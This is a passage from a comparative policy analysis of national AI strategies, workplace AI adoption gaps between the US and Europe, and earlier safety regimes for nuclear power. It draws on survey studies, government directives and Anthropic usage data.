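| China | Use of AI throughout the economy, public services and government | Over 70% "penetration" of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Orders to ministries and local governments | Training; assessment of risks to employment |
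| European Union | Adoption by industry and the public sector, with less dependence on foreign suppliers | 75% of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030 (an older target) | About €1 billion from existing programmes | Training |
| Japan | Become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | Half of the public using AI, and later 80% | A 2025 law that contains no penalties | Training; adapting jobs to AI |
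| South Korea | Become one of the world's top three AI powers | A place in the top three | About 10 trillion won in the 2026 budget | Training for the whole population |
| United Kingdom | Growth, better public services and successful British AI companies | Twenty times more public computing power for AI by 2030 | £2 billion in the 2025 spending review | A later pledge to train 10 million workers by 2030 |
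| India | Build AI in India and use it for social development | At least 10,000 shared AI chips, since exceeded | About 104 billion rupees over five years | Training, including in smaller cities |

China and Japan set targets for use, while Britain and India set targets for equipment. A country can meet an equipment target without any hospital or factory changing how it works. A target for use can also mean little if its terms are undefined. The Chinese directive does not define "penetration", so if a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get much of the way to its 2027 target as people replace their old phones.

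The public money is small compared with private spending. The Commission's €1 billion has to cover ten industries and the public sector, while Amazon plans to spend about that much on capital investment every two days in 2026. A government can make up for a small budget by promising to buy what it has helped to develop, but few strategies link funding to purchasing in this way. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, quotes researchers who complain that Britain pays for computing power and research without getting institutions to commit to adopting the results.

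All seven governments promise training for workers. In the automation rule, publicly funded training lowers *D*, the cost of displacing a worker, because trained people find new jobs faster. An employer that bears part of that cost would then have slightly more reason to automate. Training can still be good for workers, but it does not steer firms towards using AI to assist them.

The White House promises that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it, and backs this promise with training, tax relief for training and better statistics. Lawyers cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) say the plan leaves out discrimination, pay and other legal issues that AI raises at work. The Chinese directive goes further on paper, telling officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs.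 Neither text gives workers any rights, but a strategy is the wrong place to look for them, since German workers' rights over AI come mostly from a law decades older than any AI strategy.

### What researchers find when they code the texts

Seven texts are too few to reveal a pattern, and a reader who expects national differences will probably find them. Faveri and Bhasin studied 74 English-language strategies more systematically, counting updated versions separately. They listed the recurring goals, methods and principles, then recorded whether each strategy included each item and kept the supporting passage when it did.

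The strategies are very alike. Of the 74, 71 include supporting national research as a goal, 68 the ethical use of AI, 61 building national capacity, and 59 becoming a leader in AI. Only 23 include human rights and 15 national security, although some governments deal with security in separate defence documents. About four-fifths of the strategies share the ambition to lead, so it can't be used to distinguish one institutional model from another.

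This method gives a single sentence the same score as a funded programme, so it probably overstates how much governments agree. Faveri and Bhasin also conclude that strategies have become more alike over time, but they rely on yearly totals, which they acknowledge partly reflect how many strategies came out each year. Governments published 18 of the strategies in 2019 and 5 in 2025.

Members of the African Union followed their regional strategy more closely than members of the European Union followed theirs. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity of their own use the regional text as a template. If so, a national strategy may reflect the template its drafters used more than their country's institutions.

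People often sort countries into an American, a European and a Chinese model of AI policy. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, object that these labels describe different kinds of thing. "American innovation" is about what AI should deliver, "European regulation" is about how to govern it, and "Chinese state-led development" is about both. They scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes and grouped countries with similar scores. The themes were ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored meaning rather than keywords, so two texts with different vocabulary could still get similar scores.

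None of the four resulting groups matches a familiar bloc. The United States is in a growth-oriented group with Britain, Sweden, Bangladesh and Brazil. Germany, France, Saudi Arabia and South Korea are in a group that stresses ethics and regulation. China is with India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore in a group that emphasises the economy and public services. The fourth group, which includes Finland and the United Arab Emirates, puts little emphasis on any of the themes.

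These groups also allow a rough test of Hall and Soskice's typology. Four of their six liberal economies (the United States, Britain, Australia and Ireland) are in the growth-oriented group, while Canada and New Zealand are in Germany's group. Antoine and Chalmers name seven of the ten coordinated economies. These seven are spread over all four groups, with four of them (Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden) in the growth-oriented group. Knowing whether a country is liberal or coordinated therefore does very little to help predict what its strategy will emphasise.

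The test's result depends on which document represents each country. Antoine and Chalmers used the American plan of July 2025. American institutions did not change over the next eight months, but Antoine and Chalmers note that the administration's shorter legislative proposals of March 2026 would have placed the United States differently.

Kumar and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They coded 24 policy documents from the European Union, the United States, China and the Indo-Pacific on four dimensions: who bears social risks, who has regulatory authority, how policy includes labour, and how ethics becomes part of institutions. They distinguish a rights-based model (the EU), a market-driven one (the United States), a state-centric one (China), a developmental one (India) and a hybrid (Australia, Japan and Singapore). They found similar ethical language in many regions,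 and attribute the differences in enforcement and social protection to political and economic institutions.

This typology has five models for only seven jurisdictions, so it was almost certain to fit. It also draws on an average of only three or four documents per jurisdiction. Kumar and colleagues chose their coding categories with a theory of institutions in mind, which made them likely to find institutional differences, and policy documents alone cannot show what caused those differences.

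The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measured different things. Antoine and Chalmers scored the themes that governments write about, while Kumar and colleagues mostly scored how governments allocate authority and risk. Countries can want similar things from AI and still disagree about who should enforce the rules. A government's language can also be very different from its law. *India's AI Policy Landscape* finds that India's official guidance consistently uses the language of rights, while its statutes define the state's discretion more firmly than they define safeguards.

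### Canada and China before the chatbot boom

*Technological trajectories as an outcome of the structure-agency interplay*, by Gherhes, Yu and colleagues, compares how AI developed in Canada and China using 125 interviews, which can reveal causes that official texts leave out. In Canada, stable institutions and the people who worked to maintain them led to a focus on scientific research and ethics, and companies were slow to turn the research into products. In China, loose regulation, low barriers to entry and enthusiasm for new things led to a focus on commercial products, and large technology companies and the government dominated the field.

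Gherhes and colleagues describe China's AI path, not Canada's, as the market-driven one, although Canada is a liberal market economy and China a state-led one. Public research funding mattered more in Canada than its market institutions would suggest, and Chinese firms had more freedom than "state-led" implies. A comparison of two countries cannot show which of their many differences led to the different paths. The description of China is also dated, because the government now has binding rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI, including rules on what a chatbot may say.

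### Rules about what a model may say

Most national strategies concern what organisations use AI for. China and the United States also have rules about the answers AI models give. These rules affect the behaviour a developer specifies rather than the deployer's purpose.

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official values that include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must also prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms national unity. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the authorities.

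A technical document from 2024 turns these principles into a test. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the listed risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. This limit prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse to discuss politics at all.

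The American rules apply to what the government buys. In the Action Plan, the White House proposed that federal agencies contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". An executive order issued the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles. Models should be truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, meaning that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the models' answers. Under guidance from December 2025, agencies are to put these principles into contracts and ask vendors for documentation and a way to report bad answers. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing the system.

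The American government acts through contracts, so a developer that dislikes the terms can give up federal customers. It does not examine chatbots' politics before the public can use them. The Chinese government requires prior approval, and a developer that fails the test cannot legally offer its service to the public. This difference fits the theory of national models fairly well.

The aims differ less than the methods. The American order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to be excluded, and the Action Plan proposed deleting references to that subject, misinformation and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. A government that decides which views count as bias is taking a political position, even if it calls the result neutral. Supporters of the order can reply that any customer may specify what it wants, and that vendors can sell everyone else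 a different version. But maintaining two versions costs money, so a developer might prefer to adjust the model it sells to everybody. The contract terms would then affect people who have no dealings with the government.

### Private money and national plans

If strategies guided practice, investment should follow them. *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them* (Kerry and Mishra, 2026) mapped private investment in AI companies from 2014 to 2025 and found that countries mostly specialised in fields close to their existing industries. Japanese money went into robotics, manufacturing and transport; German and French money into industrial automation, medical technology and legal software; and Indian money into finance, wellness and education. American investors funded companies in almost every field.

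This pattern suggests that industry mix explains where the money goes better than stated aims do. Many governments write about the environment, for example, but environmental technology received only 0.03 per cent of the money. However, Kerry and Mishra add up twelve years of investment, so their totals cannot show whether money moved after a government published its strategy. Their results also depend heavily on how they define their categories. They put less than 0.01 per cent of funding in transportation, probably because they count self-driving vehicles separately. Transport came first in the OECD's figures, which include those vehicles.

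### Did the United States do what its plan proposed?

The administration acted quickly on the parts of the plan that reduced regulation and brought AI into government. On the day the plan came out, it issued orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI, and in December 2025 it issued another to counter state AI laws (White House, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*). A June 2026 order barred the use of its provisions to create mandatory licences for new models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department and the national laboratories are to build a shared platform for scientific data (Fortune, 2025).

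Federal purchases also moved in the stated direction. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their assistants for $1. In December, the Pentagon opened a platform that gave its roughly three million staff access to commercial language models. Spending would understate this shift, because a $1 contract can bring a system to thousands of offices.

But agencies were adopting AI before the plan existed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 over the same period. The Pentagon also awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading developers in the weeks before the White House published the plan. The plan may have accelerated a trend that better models had already started.

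The plan's promises to workers had less support in the budget. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* (Sonderling, 2025) described the Labor Department's part of the plan as teaching workers to use AI. Yet two months before the plan appeared, the administration had proposed merging federal job-training programmes and cutting their combined funding by about $1.6 billion. It had also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, although the plan gives the foundation a role in training and research. Congress rejected most of the cut to the foundation. Practice followed the plan's aims when they matched what the administration already wanted, such as lighter regulation, but mostly did not when they needed new money.

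### Did China?

China's leaders first used the phrase "AI Plus" in 2024, more than a year before the directive that set numerical targets. In January 2025 the company DeepSeek released a free model that rivalled much more expensive American ones, and local governments began installing it within weeks. That February, Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 AI "digital employees" to handle documents and sort residents' requests. The official count of generative AI users rose from 249 million to 515 million in the first half of 2025.

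Adoption was therefore moving in the stated direction before the State Council set targets for it. Officials may have understood the leadership's wishes from the first slogan. Or people may have wanted a good free product, and the State Council then wrote a popular trend into policy. The timing fits both explanations, so a better test would compare fields that the directive favours with similar fields it leaves out.

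Ministries have since turned the general aim into specific tasks. A January 2026 manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents and 500 model applications by 2027. Such things are easy to count, which gives local officials a reason to announce projects that factories barely use. The Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* cites the more than 1,100 companies that showed AI applications at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 as a sign that the strategy is partly working. But an exhibition is much weaker evidence of how customers use AI than of what companies want to sell.

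The texts also leave out some of what the state buys. The directive includes public safety among its many fields, but nothing in it suggests the link between unrest and police purchases that Beraja and colleagues found in contracts.

### Is America pursuing the frontier and China diffusion?

Many commentators say that the United States wants the most capable AI models, while China wants to spread good-enough models through its economy. If they are right, this would be a clear case of two institutional models giving the same technology different purposes.

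Good evidence supports the Chinese half. The AI Plus targets are about using AI. According to the Green European Journal, the five-year plan for 2026–2030 mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across most tasks) only once, as something to explore. The journal argues that Beijing's policy follows the logic of Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries gain most from spreading a technology widely.

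The White House describes AI as a race that the United States must win and insists on having the most powerful systems in the world. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* says the US plan stresses export controls, research with military uses and dominance in frontier models. In September 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

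The same American plan contains strong evidence against the claim. It identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and no longer the supply of models or tools. It proposes test sites where companies could try AI under relaxed rules, along with national efforts in health care, energy and farming. The official web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, attributes economic growth and new jobs to the uses of technology, a view very close to Ding's.

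Chinese developers are still trying to build frontier models. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have said they want to build artificial general intelligence, and by some estimates the best Chinese models are only three to six months behind the American ones. Such a small gap suggests that China cares about more than diffusion.

Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates companies from governments. Leading developers in the United States and China are trying to build more capable models, and both governments want their economies to use them. Outsiders mostly notice frontier development in the United States because American developers can spend far more, and adoption campaigns in China because Chinese officials have more influence over local governments and state-owned firms.

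China's emphasis on adoption may also have a cause that has little to do with its institutions. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, which makes it expensive for them to compete to build the largest model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their choice of other kinds of progress to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. A government whose companies are behind also has good reason to argue that using AI matters more than inventing it. The European Union and Japan have very different institutions from China, but they also trail the United States at the frontier, and their strategies also emphasise adoption.

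If limited computing power explains China's emphasis on diffusion, Chinese policy should shift towards the largest models as domestic chips improve. If the institutional model explains it, officials should keep putting diffusion first even when their developers have all the computing power they want.

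## How much of the gap in AI use between countries do institutions explain?

The United States leads Europe in using AI at work as well as in building it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands for *Mind the Gap*. In January and February 2026, 43 per cent of the Americans used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32 per cent of the Europeans. Among the European countries, Britain had the highest rate, at 36 per cent, and Italy the lowest, at 26 per cent.

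The gap is wider when measured in hours. Americans spent 5.2 per cent of all working time using AI, roughly double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap is also growing. Between the middle of 2025 and early 2026, the share of workers using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States and by at most 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy.

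The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Bick and colleagues recruited about 3,000 people per country from an online panel and weighted the answers to match each workforce. Their results for Germany and Italy differ from those of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, by 9.9 and 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the whole transatlantic gap. Eurostat worded its question differently, which may explain some of the difference. Surveys of firms differ even more. Eurostat found that 26 per cent of German firms used AI in early 2025, while a survey of senior executives a year later, which gave large firms more weight, found that 65 per cent did.

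### What a different workforce explains

Differences in the make-up of the workforce are a more likely explanation for the gap than price, since AI products cost about the same on both sides of the Atlantic. Some kinds of worker use AI far more than others. In the seven countries, university graduates were on average 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI. In the United States, 53 per cent of workers in workplaces with more than 250 employees used it, compared with 26 per cent in those with fewer than 10.

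Bick and colleagues measured this effect with an *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, which splits the difference between two groups into a part due to their different make-up and a remainder. As an invented example, suppose half of American workers have office jobs, and 60 per cent of office workers and 20 per cent of other workers use AI, so the national rate is 40 per cent. In a European country, 40 per cent of workers have office jobs and the two rates are 50 and 15 per cent, so the national rate is 29 per cent, 11 points lower. If the European country kept its own job mix but each group used AI at the American rate, its national rate would be 36 per cent. The difference in job mix therefore accounts for 4 points of the gap, and the other 7 arise because Europeans in the same kind of job use AI less.

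In general, if *X* is the share of workers of each kind and *β* is the rate at which each kind uses AI, the gap is

(*X* in the US − *X* in Europe) × *β* in the US + *X* in Europe × (*β* in the US − *β* in Europe),

added up over all kinds of worker. The first term is composition and the second is the remainder.

For employees in both rounds of the survey, the average gap was 10.9 points, of which composition accounted for 6.1. Occupation, industry and workplace size accounted for two-thirds of those 6.1 points, and age, education and sex for the rest. Composition accounted for the entire gap in Sweden but none of it in Britain, which would be expected to use even less AI if its workforce had the same composition as America's.

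The results for Britain and Sweden are hard to reconcile with the usual typology, in which liberal institutions should encourage AI use. After adjusting for composition, liberal Britain still differs from the United States, while coordinated Sweden does not lag behind. Germany fits the theory better because much of its gap remains after the adjustment, but so does much of the gap in France and Italy, which belong to neither type.

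Some of the 6.1 points may be an indirect effect of national institutions, as with Germany's large car industry. Germany trains many young people through apprenticeships who in the United States might have gone to university, which lowers its share of graduates. Labour laws that apply only above a certain number of employees can give firms a reason to stay small. The remaining 4.8 points do not measure the direct effect of institutions, because they also include language, attitudes to technology, management and anything else the decomposition left out.

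### Management or labour law?

Bick and colleagues think management is a likely explanation for much of the remainder, as it was for the earlier gap in computer use. They compared national rates of AI use by firms with scores from the World Management Survey, for which researchers interview managers about how they run their firms. The correlation was 0.81 for any use of AI and 0.83 for its use in producing goods and services.

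The first figure rests on eight countries, so a standard calculation puts the true correlation anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.96. The second rests on nine. The management scores come from manufacturers in 2013 and 2014, whereas much of today's AI use is in offices. *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), the researchers' own summary, acknowledges that a correlation from so few countries is of limited value.

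The evidence from individual workers is better. In a 2026 survey, employees reported whether their workplace linked rewards to individual performance, promoted people for performance rather than length of service, and acted against persistent poor performers. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on an index of these answers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI, and the relationship held within each country.

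The index stopped predicting AI use once Bick and colleagues accounted for whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, gave them AI tools or trained them. Among workers who had received neither tools nor training, 47 per cent used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10 per cent if not. Among those who had received tools but no encouragement or training, 21 per cent used AI. Training made no difference after accounting for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42 per cent of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17 per cent in France and 16 per cent in Italy.

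When Bick and colleagues added encouragement to the decomposition, composition and encouragement together accounted for more than 95 per cent of the gap in five of the six European countries, and for 67 per cent in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80 per cent of the average gap and composition alone for 55 per cent, so the two must overlap, probably because the kinds of firm that are more common in the United States are also more likely to encourage AI use.

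However, employers' encouragement is so closely tied to AI use that it explains less of the gap than these figures suggest. An insurer that has bought an AI system for its claims handlers will tell them to use it. Managers may also endorse a tool that their staff have already adopted, and workers who use AI may be more likely to remember being encouraged. Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the research, describes the major part of the gap as "driven by management practices", but Bick and colleagues found only an association. They leave open whether this style of management leads firms to promote AI or both reflect some deeper trait of the organisation. The decomposition also does not explain why American employers encourage AI more.

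Labour institutions may be part of the answer, because they affect all three management practices in the index. Industry-wide wage agreements limit how far a manager can reward one employee over another, and a German works council has to agree to a performance-pay scheme. Seniority rules govern promotion in many public services, and the survey included public employees. Dismissal law restricts what a manager can do about poor performers. A low score can mean that managers are restricted in using these practices rather than bad at managing, so controlling for management can hide the effect of labour law.

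Labour law cannot be the whole explanation either, because the index predicted AI use among workers in the same country, who are mostly under the same law. In Britain in 2023, 2 per cent of firms in the bottom tenth for management used AI, compared with 20 per cent in the top tenth. British managers also have more freedom than German ones to dismiss staff and set pay, yet Britain has the largest share of its gap still unexplained.

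A German manager who needs the works council's agreement before switching on an AI system might hold off on encouraging staff to use AI until the manager and council have agreed on terms, even though no law forbids recommending it. Researchers could test this by comparing how much managers encourage AI use in German workplaces with and without a council, matched by size and industry. Bick and colleagues' published results do not include this comparison.

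### Dismissal law and AI in fifteen countries

Gilbert Cette, Giuseppe Nicoletti and Océane Vernerey measured labour law separately from management in a 2026 study for the Productivity Institute, a British research organisation. The study, *Artificial Intelligence*, covers 24 industries in 15 EU countries and uses Eurostat's surveys of firms from 2021 to 2025.

Like Presidente in his study of robots, Cette and colleagues compared industries within countries. They asked whether countries with strict dismissal laws were further behind in industries where staff turnover is normally high, since dismissal law matters more to firms that often lose or replace staff. They identified high-turnover industries using American figures, which European laws are unlikely to have influenced.

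Strict dismissal law was associated with less AI use in high-turnover industries. The association was clear for an overall index of AI use and for the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI, but not for the share using none. The law may therefore limit how widely a firm uses AI more than whether it starts using it. Cette and colleagues suggest that strict rules make it expensive to reorganise a workforce around a new technology.

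Cette and colleagues found that industries used more AI if they invested more in organisational capital, which mostly means managerial skills, or in computer training and specialists. They controlled for both, and dismissal law was still associated with AI use. This weakens the claim that management explains the gap and institutions do not. Regulation outside the labour market also mattered. Industries used less AI if they relied heavily on suppliers, such as energy or telecommunications companies, that national rules protected from competition.

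The study's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if industries in the same country were independent, when fifteen countries provide only fifteen different sets of dismissal rules. Countries with strict dismissal law may also share other features that matter most in high-turnover industries, such as heavy use of temporary contracts, and these could explain part of the result. Because the United States was not in the sample, the study cannot show how many points of the transatlantic gap are due to dismissal law.

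Under the automation rule, less AI use in strict countries might mean less automation. It could also mean less assistance, because a firm may need to move people between jobs to get much out of an AI assistant. Eurostat's categories do not separate the two, since one category covers AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. A bank that replaced its loan officers with AI and a bank that used AI to advise them could both report the same category.

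### Employees' influence in thirty-five countries

Institutions also affect how much say employees have at work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. In 2024, 12 per cent of them used generative AI at work, with national rates ranging from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. These rates are lower than those in *Mind the Gap* partly because the interviews took place almost two years earlier and covered poorer countries.

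AI use varied widely by occupation. In the fifth of jobs least suited to language models, 1.5 per cent of workers used AI, compared with almost 25 per cent in the fifth most suited to them. But among employees, AI use still differed between countries after Henseke controlled for occupation, industry, education, workplace size and several other characteristics, so these characteristics do not fully explain the differences within Europe.

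Henseke also found that, among employees in the same occupation whose jobs suited AI, those with more influence over decisions at work were more likely to use it. For example, their managers might consult them before setting objectives and let them help improve how the work is done. This is further evidence against the idea that giving workers a say generally holds back technology.

The same relationship did not appear between countries. Countries where employees had more influence on average were not clearly better at turning suitable jobs into AI use (correlation 0.19, which could easily be due to chance). The best predictor was the share of workers who used a computer almost all the time (correlation 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, those where more workers had received training in the past year did better, while output per worker made no difference.

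On this evidence, training explains differences between countries better than employees' influence does, which gives some support to the view that coordinated economies benefit from their training systems. But Henseke's measure of training counts a one-day course the same as a year of study, and it has no direct connection to apprenticeships or industry-wide bargaining. The measure of influence also includes informal influence, so an employee with a friendly manager and no works council could score higher than one with an inactive council.

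Henseke also found that workers who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than others to report that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to report that it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been the first to try AI, so Henseke predicted AI use in each broad occupation from how well its tasks suited AI and how common AI was in the rest of the country's workforce, then checked whether higher predicted use went with more task changes.

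It did not, for either lost or new tasks, but the estimates are too imprecise to exclude large effects. If AI use in an occupation went from nobody to everyone, the share of workers reporting new tasks could fall by about 22 percentage points or rise by about 42. The interviews also took place when most employers had barely begun to plan around AI.

### How much AI is not the same as what for

Even a complete explanation of the gap in AI use would leave open what employers want AI to do. Suppose, with invented proportions, that a third of American AI users and half of European ones work with systems meant to replace labour. Since 43 per cent of American workers and 32 per cent of European workers use AI, about 14 per cent of American workers and 16 per cent of European workers would work with such systems, so Europe would have more automation despite using less AI.

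The Weizenbaum survey asked German companies about their aims in using AI, but *Mind the Gap* has no equivalent question for employers in its seven countries. Eurostat asks European firms which business functions they use AI for, such as marketing, logistics or accounting. The answers don't establish firms' aims, because an accounting system could either replace bookkeepers or check their work.

AI companies' own records are another source. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal.

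| Country | Claude use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| United States | 3.62 |
| Canada | 2.91 |
| United Kingdom | 2.67 |
| France | 1.94 |
| Japan | 1.86 |
| Germany | 1.84 |

The three liberal economies in the table are ahead of the two coordinated ones, Japan and Germany. But the liberal economies also have English as a main language and closer links to Silicon Valley, which the report suggests make people more aware of Claude. The scores also reflect one company's popularity, so a country whose workers prefer ChatGPT would appear to use little AI.

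Across a wider range of countries, AI use varies with the kind of work people do. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimated how much of the work in 101 countries AI agents could take over and found a correlation of 0.86 with Claude use per person of working age. This supports the composition explanation, although the study used Anthropic's own models to rate the jobs, which may have inflated the correlation. The sample also runs from very poor countries to very rich ones, and the reasons AI use differs between Nigeria and the United States may have little to do with the reasons it differs between Germany and the United States. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) relies less on one company's data because it adds statistics from OpenAI and Microsoft, but all three sets of figures measure only how much people use AI.

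Anthropic's data also show that people in low-use countries tend to hand over whole tasks to Claude more often, as mentioned earlier. After adjusting for the mix of tasks, the automated share of use is about 3.1 percentage points lower for each extra point on the scale in the table. The difference between the American and German scores would therefore predict an automated share about 5.5 percentage points lower in the United States than in Germany. A simple version of the institutional theory would predict the reverse, because American employers can dismiss workers more easily.

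The country comparison is not a fair test of that theory because it covers Claude's free and individual paid accounts. The theory is about employers, but the users of these accounts usually decide for themselves how to use them. According to Anthropic, businesses that connect Claude to their own software are significantly more likely than consumers to automate tasks. Comparing those businesses by country would be a much better way to learn what employers want.

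Many conversations also have nothing to do with a job. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced measures that separate work from personal and educational use. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified around 35 per cent of weekday conversations and just under half of weekend ones as personal. The topics of conversation also partly reflect a country's industries. Indians ask for help with software unusually often, as expected given India's large IT sector.

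Differences in product choice can also look like differences in national preference. The June report rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, scored 0.37 points higher than those in the ordinary chat and office products. About two-thirds of this difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human request. A country where Claude Code is popular could therefore appear keener on automation even if its workers have the same jobs and receive the same instructions from employers as workers elsewhere.

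Bick and colleagues also asked users how much longer their work would have taken without AI. Averaged over all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 2.3 per cent of working hours in the United States and 1.4 per cent in the six European countries, or about 55 and 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. The survey did not record what employers did with this time, which would be better evidence of the goals AI was used to pursue.

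Bick and colleagues found no clear sign that industries with more AI use lost jobs relative to others, either in the United States or in 29 European countries. Such losses would be expected if employers had mainly cut staff. In Europe, 10 percentage points more AI use by firms was associated with about 1.9 percentage points less employment growth between 2019 and 2025, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

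## Did national models predict safety rules for earlier hazardous technologies?

The law limits how organisations can use AI, so national institutions may also affect its purposes through the rules they produce. A country's *safety regime* is the set of laws, official bodies and company commitments that limit a technology's risks. Governments built such regimes for nuclear reactors, industrial chemicals, medicines and genetically modified crops long before they considered one for AI.

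The procedure and the strictness of a regulatory regime need separate tests. Procedure determines whom officials consult, what evidence they need and who settles disputes. Strictness is how little risk the final rule allows. The theory of national models predicts procedure fairly clearly. In a liberal market economy, regulators and firms should fight in public hearings and in court. In a coordinated market economy, they should negotiate through associations and committees. The theory gives no obvious reason to expect stricter rules from either method.

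### Reactors in the United States and France

*Nuclear Politics* (Jasper, 1990) reports that France, Sweden and the United States had very similar nuclear policies at the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis, but that they soon diverged. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) reports that American utilities had ordered 231 reactors by the end of 1974. They ordered only 15 more, none after 1977, and cancelled 134 between 1970 and 1989. France cancelled two and eventually got more than 75 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

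The French public was not much keener on reactors. Support for nuclear power fell from 74 per cent in 1974 to 47 per cent in 1978, and a 1977 protest at Creys-Malville left one person dead and 100 injured. But French opponents had fewer ways to delay reactors.

| | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of reactors | More than 50 utilities, mostly private | One state-owned utility, EDF |
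| Public role in licensing | At least six points of access, including hearings | Written comments at an early stage |
| Court cases | 15 against the regulator in 1975, 83 in 1982 | Two suspended permits, both restored within six months |
| Finance | Shares and bonds; state commissions set electricity prices | National budget and bonds; the national government approved prices |
| Average construction delay, 1974–84 | About 39 months | 5.5 months |

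Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest for years before it can sell any electricity. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent a year, a 39-month delay adds about $360 million to its debt, and a 5.5-month delay about $45 million. American utilities also could not be sure of recovering their costs. Louisiana's commission ruled that one utility's $1.4 billion investment in a reactor had been imprudent, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Campbell (1986) argues in *The state, capital formation, and industrial planning* that differences in the two governments' capacity to supply finance help explain the American collapse and the French success.

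Delmas and Heiman use a model to explain why American courts mattered more after 1970. As an invented example, suppose policy is scored from 0, the most favourable to nuclear power, to 10, the least. Congress overrules judges only if they go outside the range it will tolerate. If that range is 1 to 3 and the judges prefer 6, they can move policy only as far as 3. Once environmental groups have divided Congress and it tolerates anything from 4 to 8, the judges can set policy at 6. In France, opponents rarely succeeded in court and the government controlled parliament, so a similar change in public opinion hardly affected policy.

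However, the United States already had independent courts and divided powers during its nuclear boom. According to an earlier theory, such institutions should make a government's promises to investors more credible, and Delmas and Heiman had to add the rise of opposition groups to make the theory fit the American case. Institutions can therefore explain how the opposition slowed construction, but not why it arose when it did.

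In Resources' *French Lessons*, Jasper argues that bad management and construction caused far more of the costly delays than opponents or regulators did. A few American utilities, such as Duke Power, had the same federal regulator as the rest but built reactors almost as cheaply as the French. Others delayed on purpose because demand for electricity had stopped growing, and then publicly blamed the regulators. American utilities also had plenty of coal, gas and hydroelectric power to fall back on, as a policy paper from the French institute Ifri points out.

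The number of reactors a country builds is also a poor measure of how strict it is about safety. The American regulator issued or proposed 535 rules between 1975 and 1983. France relied more on the utility EDF, which Jasper considers better managed and more respectful of the dangers than many American utilities. But EDF had built nearly identical reactors, so admitting a flaw in one could mean shutting them all down. When inspectors found cracks in 1979, EDF's unions attacked its secrecy. One large union, the CFDT, regularly raised technical problems that might otherwise have stayed hidden. In the United States, campaigners and their lawyers largely did this work.

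### Germany and Sweden do not fit the types

West Germany, like France, was not a liberal economy, but lawsuits shaped its nuclear regulation as they did in the United States. *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1984) describes West German licensing as being as complex as the American system. Seven state authorities issued licences, each with its own technical inspectors, and citizens could sue. In the mid-1970s, their lawsuits stopped four plants and brought nuclear construction close to a halt.

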